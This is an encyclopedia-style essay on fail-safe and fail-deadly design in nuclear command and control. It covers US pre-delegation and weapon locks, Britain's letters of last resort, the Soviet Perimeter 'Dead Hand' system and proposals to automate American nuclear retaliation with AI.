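# Fail-deadly and fail-safe design in nuclear command and autonomous weapons

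## The always/never dilemma and how the United States and Britain answered it

Fail-safe and fail-deadly designs determine in advance what a weapon system does when its orders stop arriving. In a fail-safe system, a failure, including the loss of communication or control, leads to no weapon use. In a fail-deadly system, the loss of communication or control leads to weapon use or releases the authority to use weapons to a person or machine further down the chain. Both terms are used mainly in nuclear strategy, but they also apply to uncrewed conventional weapons, which can lose contact with an operator for ordinary reasons.

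The choice is hard for a nuclear force because silence is ambiguous. A dead line to headquarters can mean that a missile has destroyed the capital or that a telephone switch has broken. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles in the Cold War, faced this problem in November 1961. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD, the air-defence command, and with the early-warning radar sites, whose lines were supposed to be independent of one another. Officers had to assume a Soviet first strike. The cause was a single AT&T switch in Colorado, and a bomber crew averted a response by speaking to a radar site directly. A press account of what seems to be the same alarm, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, reports that the alert lasted four minutes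 and that the bombers reached the runways but never took off.

A commander in that position could hold fire after a real attack, or start a nuclear war because of a broken switch. An enemy who expects the first error has a reason to strike first, since there would be no retaliation. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely. Requiring more proof before firing, for example, raises the chance that the proof never comes. False alarms are common enough to matter. NORAD computers produced false attack warnings on 3 and 6 June 1980, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* documents, and an airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before officers noticed that the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

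### Feaver's dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never be used otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often weaken the other. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* similarly requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

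"Never" covers both accidents, which come from sloppy handling or faulty design, and unauthorised use, where military personnel fire without permission. Even a loyal field commander may do so if their position is about to fall and they see no other way to avoid defeat.

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) distinguished a system that fails safe from one that "fails impotent". A warhead that stays inert when dropped has failed safe, while an arsenal that legitimate leaders cannot use after an attack has failed impotent. Deterrence suffers if an enemy can count on the second kind of failure. The same device can often produce either result. For example, a lock that needs a code from Washington keeps a thief from using the weapon, but it also keeps the crew from using it if Washington has been destroyed.

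States deal with the dilemma largely by deciding who holds the means to use nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep those means. They may store warheads apart from missiles, fit coded locks and write detailed procedures for every contingency. Under delegative control, commanders hold assembled weapons that they can physically fire. Most arsenals fall between the two.

In "Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations", an article from the winter of 1992–93, Feaver proposed that two factors lead a state to delegate more control over its nuclear weapons. The first is stable relations between civilians and the military, since leaders who trust their officers can take that risk. The second is "time-urgency", the degree to which leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use, which rises with the likelihood of war and with the vulnerability of the weapons and the command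 system.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, applied both propositions to India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, after Feaver had written. Neither proposition predicted the two countries' systems well. India has never had a military coup, yet its civilians keep the warheads apart from the delivery vehicles and control the two codes that enable them. Pakistan has had several coups, yet its officers have the physical ability to assemble and fire weapons. This is the reverse of what the proposition about trust predicts. Time-urgency was little better as a predictor. The two countries share a border and each faces a stronger rival, so they are under similar pressure, but their systems are opposite. Two countries are a small sample, though, and Pakistan is a difficult case because its generals also ran the government for long periods,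 so leaving the weapons with the army was hardly delegation. Britain fits the proposition about trust rather well, since it has stable civil-military relations and a delegative system, which it kept after the Soviet threat had gone.

### Bombers that turned back and weapons with locks

SAC's bombers followed a fail-safe rule. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so SAC wanted them in the air as soon as a warning came, before anyone could confirm it. From the late 1950s, crews could therefore take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but only as far as a fixed point outside Soviet airspace. There they turned back unless they had received an authenticated order to go on, so a false alarm would waste only fuel. SAC first called the procedure "fail safe" and later "positive control".

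The bombers depended on receiving the go order, so an enemy who jammed the radio or destroyed headquarters at the right moment would, in principle, have sent them home with their bombs still aboard. Keeping armed aircraft aloft also led to accidents, and crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. Ballistic missiles could not be launched to await a go order in the same way, because nobody can call one back after launch.

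American designers turned to permissive action links (PALs) for weapons on the ground. These devices keep a weapon inert until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, where an ally, a thief or a force that overran a garrison might otherwise have had a working bomb. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) classes PALs as "use control", meaning measures that permit authorised use and prevent or delay any other. A captor with enough time and skill might get round the lock, so it is partly meant to give the owners time to recover or destroy the weapon.

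The two-person rule applies the same idea to people by barring any one individual from having the access needed to arm or launch a weapon. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers had to authenticate an order and turn separate keys. If no order arrives, locked weapons stay locked and the keys are not turned, so the default is fail-safe. Both measures also add to what must survive an attack: the codes, the links that carry them, and a second person willing to act.

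Soldiers who fear that a lock will leave them helpless may find ways around it. Feaver uses the term "paradox of control" for the way restrictive measures give subordinates an incentive to devise work-arounds that their leaders do not know about or do not fully understand, an incentive that grows as leaders press the measures harder. In the best-known alleged example, former Minuteman launch officer Bruce Blair wrote in 2004 that SAC had for years set the missiles' unlock code to a row of zeros. The Air Force denies it. American missile submarines had no PALs during the Cold War because the Navy worried more about a submarine being cut off from its codes than about a disloyal crew.

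### Eisenhower's orders in advance

Locks on nuclear weapons do not help a force whose leaders have been killed. Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the only people who can order retaliation, led to pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Documentary proof that American presidents had done this came out only in March 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, released declassified papers under the title *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

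In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for the air defence of American territory, according to a National Security Archive account of the papers. An authorisation of May 1957 went further, and Burr, the Archive's analyst, treats it as the basis for the detailed instructions that Eisenhower approved in late 1959. Top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked American territory and nobody could reach the president. They included the heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands, according to another National Security Archive release.

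The conditions determined how fail-deadly the arrangement was. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft from The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and told them to report to the president at once. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to SAC, printed as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, describe a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States has in fact occurred, "as authenticated through prescribed procedures", and contact with the Joint Chiefs is impossible. Censors have blacked out what the commander may then do. Loss of contact alone therefore did not satisfy the condition, and a broken switch in Colorado should not have done so. The companion instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief,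 Atlantic*, add that commanders should warn crewed forces of a possible recall before they reach the target area, which preserves a small part of the bombers' fail-safe procedure within a fail-deadly one.

Commanders may not have understood their authority as the written conditions defined it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, recount that General Curtis LeMay of SAC told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The declassified conditions do not cover such a strike. Eisenhower evidently did not take a shared understanding for granted, since he asked his defence secretary to make sure that every commander was "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions.

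Up to seven senior commanders held some pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. By 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found, and it could apply even after a conventional attack. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the provisions in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any pre-delegation survives today.

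Feaver and Geers argue fairly strongly for orders written in advance. Legal succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, is slow, and few of those people would be ready to run a nuclear war. If command instead passed down the military chain, there could be several "presidents" at once as communication links failed and came back. Advance orders keep legal authority with the elected president, can be as narrow as the president likes, and cost almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive anything.

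Feaver and Geers argue against pre-delegation partly because it conflicts with PALs, the locks on the weapons. A commander who must be able to act when all contact is lost needs everything a valid launch order requires, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. A state that wants both pre-delegation and PALs has to give the codes to the people the codes might be meant to restrain. Secrecy is a further problem, because a hidden arrangement adds little to deterrence, but describing it in detail shows the enemy what to attack. Feaver and Geers find the argument for pre-delegation much stronger for air-defence weapons, which are useful only if fired within minutes and would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace. But American war plans included the possible use of thousands of these weapons, as the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous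 Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) records.

### Rockets that carried a message

The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, addressed the same fear by making the launch order harder to stop, rather than by giving commanders permission to act without one. SAC fitted a few missiles, in the later version Minuteman IIs in Missouri, with radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew would record a coded launch message and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the message in flight to bombers, submarines and missile crews, even if the ground network had been destroyed.

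The system was not fail-deadly under the definitions used here, although people sometimes list it that way. Someone with authority still had to give the order, and if nobody did, the rockets stayed in their silos. The Soviet Perimeter system also used command rockets, but it provided for the case in which the leadership was already gone. The American system made no such provision for a president who died before deciding.

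### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has relied on submarines for its strategic deterrent since 1969, with one on patrol at all times, and today it has no other kind of nuclear weapon. The submarines' crews do not need a code from London to fire. According to Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Britain declined an American offer of PAL technology, preferring to trust the professionalism of its armed forces. The safeguards on board are procedural and require several people to act together.

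Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the four submarines, saying what to do if the government no longer exists. The letters are kept in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister also names ministers who can take the decision if he or she is dead, so the letter matters only if no one with the authority to decide can be reached.

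The captain must first establish that this has happened, which is difficult from a submarine. The crew listens for very-low-frequency radio signals but avoids transmitting, since a transmission could give away the boat's position. The full procedure is secret, but according to the historian Peter Hennessy, it involves a series of checks over some time, starting with the absence of naval signals and including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A broken transmitter or receiver could explain the loss of naval signals, but a fault is a much harder explanation to accept if a civilian broadcaster has also been quiet for days. The checks guard against firing without an attack, and a hidden submarine has time to carry them out.

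The captain then opens the safe. Hennessy and others describe four choices open to a prime minister: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to leave the decision to the captain, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually named as the United States or Australia. Whether the British system is fail-deadly depends on which the prime minister chose, though it is commonly described as fail-deadly without that qualification. An order to retaliate makes it fail-deadly in the full sense. So does leaving the decision to the captain, because the loss of the government then gives the captain authority to fire. An order not to retaliate makes it fail-safe. If the submarine is put under an ally's command, the outcome depends on that ally's system.

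No outsider can tell whether the prime minister's current letter orders retaliation. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have ordered it. Denis Healey, who as defence secretary in the 1960s was one of the people who would have decided if Harold Wilson had died, said that he would not have. The deterrent looked the same from Moscow whichever man would have made the decision. An enemy has to weigh the damage the submarine could do by the chance that the letter orders retaliation, and even a modest chance of losing several cities may be enough to deter it. As long as the choice stays secret, Britain gets the deterrent effect of a fail-deadly system while its prime minister remains free to make it fail-safe.

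### When delegation comes early in a crisis

Arceneaux argues that the timing of delegation matters more than delegation itself. Every state has to delegate eventually, because soldiers and sailors fire the weapons. Some states, such as Britain, delegate in peacetime, while others wait until late in a conflict. A middle group, in which he puts Russia and North Korea, keeps tight control in peacetime but hands over usable weapons early in a crisis. He thinks this pattern makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

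According to this argument, during the handover crews fit warheads to missiles and remove technical locks, so more people can fire at the moment when information is worst. Military officers gain influence over nuclear decisions and may depart from what the politicians want. The adversary sees warheads leaving storage, cannot easily tell a precaution from preparations for an attack, and may strike first. The side that was only taking precautions then has reason to use its weapons before it loses them.

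A serious reply is that a state may delegate because its weapons and leaders really are vulnerable. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* observes of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) that some states cannot accept a force that fails impotent. If North Korea kept all its weapons locked up until late in a war, a first strike might destroy them all, and knowing this could tempt an attacker. Arceneaux grants that assertive control, though the least dangerous for crises, carries a risk of being unable to respond. His account of the danger rests on reasoning about plausible sequences of events, since no crisis has yet ended in the nuclear exchange he describes. It is still persuasive about the handover, and it suggests that a state that must delegate does better to have forces that need no visible scramble when tension rises, such as submarines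 already at sea.

### Buying time

Most ways to ease the dilemma work by making it safer to delay. A force that will survive an attack does not have to fire at the first sign of one, so a second strike (retaliation with whatever survives) can wait for better evidence. Submarines provide most of this survivability. Hardened communications, airborne command posts and dispersed successors also make delay safer, by reducing the risk that an attack leaves the president alive but unable to reach the force, or leaves nobody to decide.

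Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, takes this furthest. A RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, he would assume that the answer to a surprise nuclear attack can wait many hours, and would drop pre-delegation and launch under attack (firing before the enemy's warheads have landed) except as options at high alert. He points out that in the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s, the American command system was already expected to deliver devastating retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. If that was right, fear of decapitation was a weaker reason for pre-delegation by then than it had been in 1957.

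James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubts that a president will feel able to wait. Presidents now see their choice as launching within minutes or doing nothing. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes a third option, which he calls "decide under attack". The president orders a strike by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, but the forces wait a few hours before carrying it out. The president cancels the strike if the warning proves false, but it goes ahead if the president dies.

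| President's choice | The attack is real | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing yet | Retaliation may never come if the president dies | A close call |
| Order a delayed strike | Retaliation, even if the president dies | The president cancels, if the cancellation gets through |

Winnefeld stresses that this is not an automatic system, since a president has to start the clock. After that, the default is fail-deadly, because these forces would need a message to stop, unlike SAC's bomber crews, who needed one to go on. He accepts that one bad case remains, in which a false warning leads to a presidential order and then either the whole command system is lost in peacetime or the president is incapacitated with no successor at hand. He judges the odds of that minuscule compared with the likelihood that a president will be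 unsure in the minutes available to decide.

That judgement is reasonable if the failures are independent, but they may not be. Winnefeld mentions that a cyber attack could produce a false warning, and an intruder able to do that might also be able to block the cancellation order. Davis warns that NC3 now runs on software too complex to verify fully. In 1961 a single switch cut contact with both the warning radars and NORAD, although the circuits were supposed to be separate. A delayed strike would be much safer if the cancellation order could travel by a route that shares nothing with the warning system, but the proposal does not say how to build one.

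## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the leadership is destroyed

Perimeter is a Soviet system, still in Russian service, that uses rockets to broadcast launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has cut the ordinary links. It belongs to a wider arrangement under which a reserve command post could order retaliation if the leaders in Moscow were dead. People use the name Dead Hand for both, and also for a machine that would retaliate without a human decision. Soviet engineers designed such a machine, and the main dispute about Perimeter is whether anyone installed it.

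### The fear of decapitation

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet commission recommended riding out an American nuclear attack and retaliating with whatever survived. Planners also considered launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. They rejected it partly because Soviet radars had no forward sites and would have detected the missiles too late for a considered decision, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025).

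Waiting until after an attack to retaliate left the Soviet Union exposed to decapitation, the destruction of its leadership. Its command was highly centralised, so an attack on a few places around Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. According to a book by P. D. Smith, quoted in Slate, the leadership feared that missiles from American submarines could destroy the capital in 13 minutes.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a general responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of testimony gathered for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee arms official who joined the interview, said the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could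 have had only one target, the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles lay beyond their range.

### From permission to launch

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig's paper and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 volume that he edited, describe how that could change:

1. The supreme commander issues a "preliminary command", normally after a warning of attack. It connects the links that could carry a launch order, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to act under stated conditions. It does not order anyone to fire.
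2. Equipment at the reserve post confirms that it has lost contact with the leadership and with the central command post of the General Staff.
3. Sensors register seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. With all three conditions met, the small crew of the protected post can issue a launch order with its own authorising codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

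The arrangement is fail-safe until the preliminary command and fail-deadly after it. Even then, lost contact alone does not trigger retaliation, just as Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders also required an authenticated attack. Valery Yarynich, a Rocket Forces and General Staff veteran who helped build Perimeter, said the system would also shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed with no more signs of attack, on the assumption that someone was alive to decide. If the line was dead, authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

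It is not known how much freedom that crew had to refuse. One of the Soviet designers told Podvig that they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could have measured whether they met that goal.

### The test of 13 November 1984

American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart that day and saw nothing unusual. Blair (1993) later reconstructed the exercise in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details.

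The General Staff began the test from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message carried part of the codes that unlock the missiles and enabled the station to act by itself. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

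The test is good evidence that a distant radio station could launch an intercontinental missile by relaying the order through a rocket. It is much weaker evidence about what would trigger that order, because no nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow for the sensors to detect. Blair's account of the trigger, in which devices detect the break in communications and the explosions and then form the launch order, rests on the interviews.

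### The automatic version

In the original plan for Perimeter, a leader could switch the system on at the first signs of an attack. If its command station then received no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. Retaliation would follow if the leader died, but the leader could call it off if the alarm proved false. According to the 2001 chapter, the planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop the sequence once it was running, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it.

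Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, described a somewhat different automatic design in September 1993. He said that he and his subordinates had devised a trigger in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. His director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and Hines and colleagues recorded that the trigger "was never realized".

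Korobushin had told the same interviewer almost the opposite nine months earlier. He said that a system was in place that would launch all remaining missiles after the destruction of every leader and command centre, without anyone pushing a button. Light, radioactivity and overpressure would set it off. When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Korobushin, whom Surikov credits with stopping the automatic trigger, is therefore also one of the main witnesses that it existed. Kataev, in a separate interview, also said the system was operational by the early 1980s, with a manual switch for use in a crisis.

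The testimony of Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1990, does not clearly support either side, and the tape is unclear at one of the most important phrases. In the transcript published as *Series of five interviews*, he first describes a system in which a rocket would launch after seismic activity revealed a massive strike. A little later he says that automation is dangerous and could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the General Staff's planners rejected the idea and did not develop it in practice.

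*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the National Security Archive's summary of these interviews, reports that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed for activation only in crises. However, the passages it cites come from four men, and two of them are Surikov and Danilevich, which leaves Kataev and Korobushin. The records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews are also summaries based on notes, made years after the events.

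Western accounts have shifted towards describing retaliation as a human decision. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automated. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible. By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the Dead Hand, says the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but backed off because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. In remarks reprinted by Daily Kos (2009), he calls the officers in the bunker a "human firewall". Yarynich also describes people in a bunker at the final step.

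The best evidence on whether Soviet retaliation was ever automatic is a Soviet document from 1985, because it was written at the time and not from memory. It says that a proposal for automatic retaliation was getting too little attention, which would be an odd complaint if the system were already running. Even this document, which supports the proposal, calls for the automatic mode only in a "threatening period", with a notice to the adversary that it was on. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces never operated in this mode.

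Podvig has been less consistent about whether the system could have worked automatically. In a comment under *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), his post about the document, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) says that the capability to work automatically existed in the 1980s. Both statements can be true if the first is about the command rockets and the second is about the whole command system. That reading would also explain some of what Kataev and Korobushin said, since the equipment could have been installed without being switched on.

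It is therefore well established that the Soviet Union built and tested the command rockets, and fairly well established that it did not leave retaliation to a machine. It is unclear whether engineers ever connected sensors directly to the rockets. There are also fewer independent sources than there seem to be, because the 2001 chapter relies heavily on Blair's later work. The chapter also warns that almost no information exists about Russian command and control.

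### Why the conditions must fail separately

Invented numbers can illustrate the value of requiring both silence from the leadership and signs of explosions. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given moment is 1 in 10,000. Contact with the leadership is lost in 90% of attacks and 1% of the time otherwise. A sensor fires in 95% of attacks and gives a false signal once in 10,000 other cases. Over ten million moments, 1,000 would be real attacks.

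| What the reserve post observes | Real attacks | False cases | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence only | 900 | 99,990 | About 0.9% |
| Silence and a sensor signal, with unrelated faults | 855 | 10 | About 99% |
| Silence and a sensor signal, where whatever cuts the link also sets off the sensor one time in ten | 855 | 9,999 | About 8% |

Silence from the leadership is weak evidence of an attack because communication links fail far more often than wars start. Adding a second condition makes the evidence strong only if the two conditions give false alarms for different reasons. In the last row, a sensor that caught every real attack would raise the figure only from 7.9% to 8.3%. Removing the shared cause of false alarms would help much more.

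An earthquake could produce two false signs of an attack at once by breaking cables and shaking a seismic sensor. Checking for light and radiation too would help, because an earthquake does not produce them. A fault in the equipment that combines the signals would be worse, because extra sensors would not guard against it.

Keeping the system off until a crisis also makes an alarm more likely to be real, because an attack is more likely during a crisis. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the figure in the last row would be about 90%, so about one alarm in ten would still be false. This assumes that faults are no more common in a crisis, but they probably are, since conventional fighting can destroy communications.

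### Whether Perimeter made leaders more patient

Perimeter's defenders claim that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar has a few minutes to decide whether to fire, which may be a response to a false alarm, or wait and risk being killed. With Perimeter, the leader could give permission and wait. An informant told Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", in a passage excerpted in Slashdot's *Soviets Built a Doomsday Machine; It's Still Alive*. Yarynich said it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military, in the part of Thompson's article reprinted as History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

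The mechanism is sound in theory, and it has an advantage over Winnefeld's delayed strike, which goes ahead unless a cancellation gets through. If the warning is false, Perimeter's sensors should find no explosions, so nobody has to send a message to prevent a launch. Podvig adds that Soviet forces were not under pressure to use their missiles or lose them. According to one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

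Several of the people who built the Soviet systems described different priorities. Korobushin said his main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, the leaders could take more than 10 minutes to decide, and the order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Surikov said truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe their command system and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. If he was right, those leaders still had a strong reason to fire early, even though Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation.

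Perimeter could plausibly make leaders more willing to hold back, but this is inferred from the system's design, and there is no known case of a leader doing so because it existed. The September 1983 false alarm, when the duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of American missiles, came before the system was fully operational in January 1985. Russia has also kept the option of launching early. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies, though Podvig suspects this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

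The risk of accident also counts against Perimeter. Blair thought the probability was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. Korobushin's answer about earthquakes doesn't address that risk, because the system would be on in a crisis. The first safeguard has failed at least once. Yarynich wrote that the Rocket Forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. A 2016 RAND report, excerpted by Russia Matters, lists a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three scenarios for accidental nuclear use.

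### A secret deterrent

The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter. An enemy who does not know of a system cannot be deterred by it, and may think that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation. Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), which takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, made the same complaint when Thompson's article appeared. Britain handles this better by making the existence of its letters of last resort public and keeping only the instruction inside secret.

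Secrecy is less of a problem for the argument about patience, because Perimeter could reassure a Soviet leader whether or not anyone in Washington had heard of it. But it could reassure the leader only about what would happen after an attack, and a publicly known system might have helped to prevent one.

Podvig doubts that an announcement would have worked. The United States was very sceptical when the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Proving a claim about a hidden bunker would also have shown an enemy what to destroy. But even modest doubt could have helped to deter an attack, as with the British letters, and this is evidently why the 1985 proposal included notifying the adversary.

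### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

Sergey Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was in working order. In September 2026, Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published an investigation into the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) traces military purchases for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site.

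The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) collects what Russian officers had already published about the work. Retired Major General V. G. Khalin wrote in 2022 of preparations to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty at the bunker, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the bunker had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026, Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of carrying out an automatic retaliatory strike.

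Podvig accepts that Russia has carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody ever turned the system off. A chronology on a poster from the military unit that runs the bunker supports him by indicating that the site has operated continuously. He is fairly unconcerned about the automatic mode. If the crew's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, he asks, does it matter much whether a person turns it or the light's signal goes straight to the circuit? He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess a warning and leaders decide on the preliminary command.

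He is right that a mistake at that stage can mislead everyone after it. But the mistaken preliminary command he recounts is a reason to keep people at the later stages too. Most of the missile divisions that received it did not follow the procedure, whereas an automatic circuit would have followed it.

The Dead Hand is no longer a secret, and Russian politicians now use it in threats. At the end of July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, alluded to it in an online exchange with Donald Trump. On 1 August, Trump announced that in response he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

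## Proposals to automate nuclear retaliation with AI, and commitments to human control

In August 2019, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated system for nuclear retaliation. The paper cited Perimeter as a precedent, but the proposed system would do more and act sooner. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch.

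### The argument from shrinking time

Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes, and submarine missiles cut it to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin expect newer weapons to cut it much further. A RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle can manoeuvre so that its target is unclear until the last few seconds, and a low-flying cruise missile may escape radar. An enemy could fire such weapons at the command network first, which would leave the president with little time to decide and no reliable way to send an order.

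To address this risk of decapitation, Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance, with time to weigh the options calmly, so that retaliation would not depend on the president being alive. Eisenhower's advance orders to his commanders followed the same reasoning but relied on generals rather than software.

Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to automating retaliation with AI than their title suggests. AI is the last of their four options. The others are a force better able to survive an attack, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and new missiles near an adversary's borders that would put its leaders under the same time pressure as American leaders. They write that their main concern is not which option the United States picks. They also concede that AI's failures are numerous and that it might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

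Their first option is also the best argument against their fourth. The six-minute deadline applies only if the president has to fire before the enemy's warheads land, and submarines hidden at sea can fire afterwards. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the arsenal. The first objection is weak, because launching within six minutes would not stop missiles already in flight, though it might destroy some the enemy had held back. Losing the leadership is a more serious problem, but advance orders to human commanders, or Winnefeld's delayed strike, would address it without a machine that fires on warning.

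"Dead hand" is a slightly misleading name for the American proposal. Unlike Perimeter, which required signs of nuclear explosions, the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. It would therefore launch on warning with nobody making the final decision, so a false warning would be enough to start a war. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

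### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe a siren, a large red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike", and a computer that gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Petrov had what he called "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

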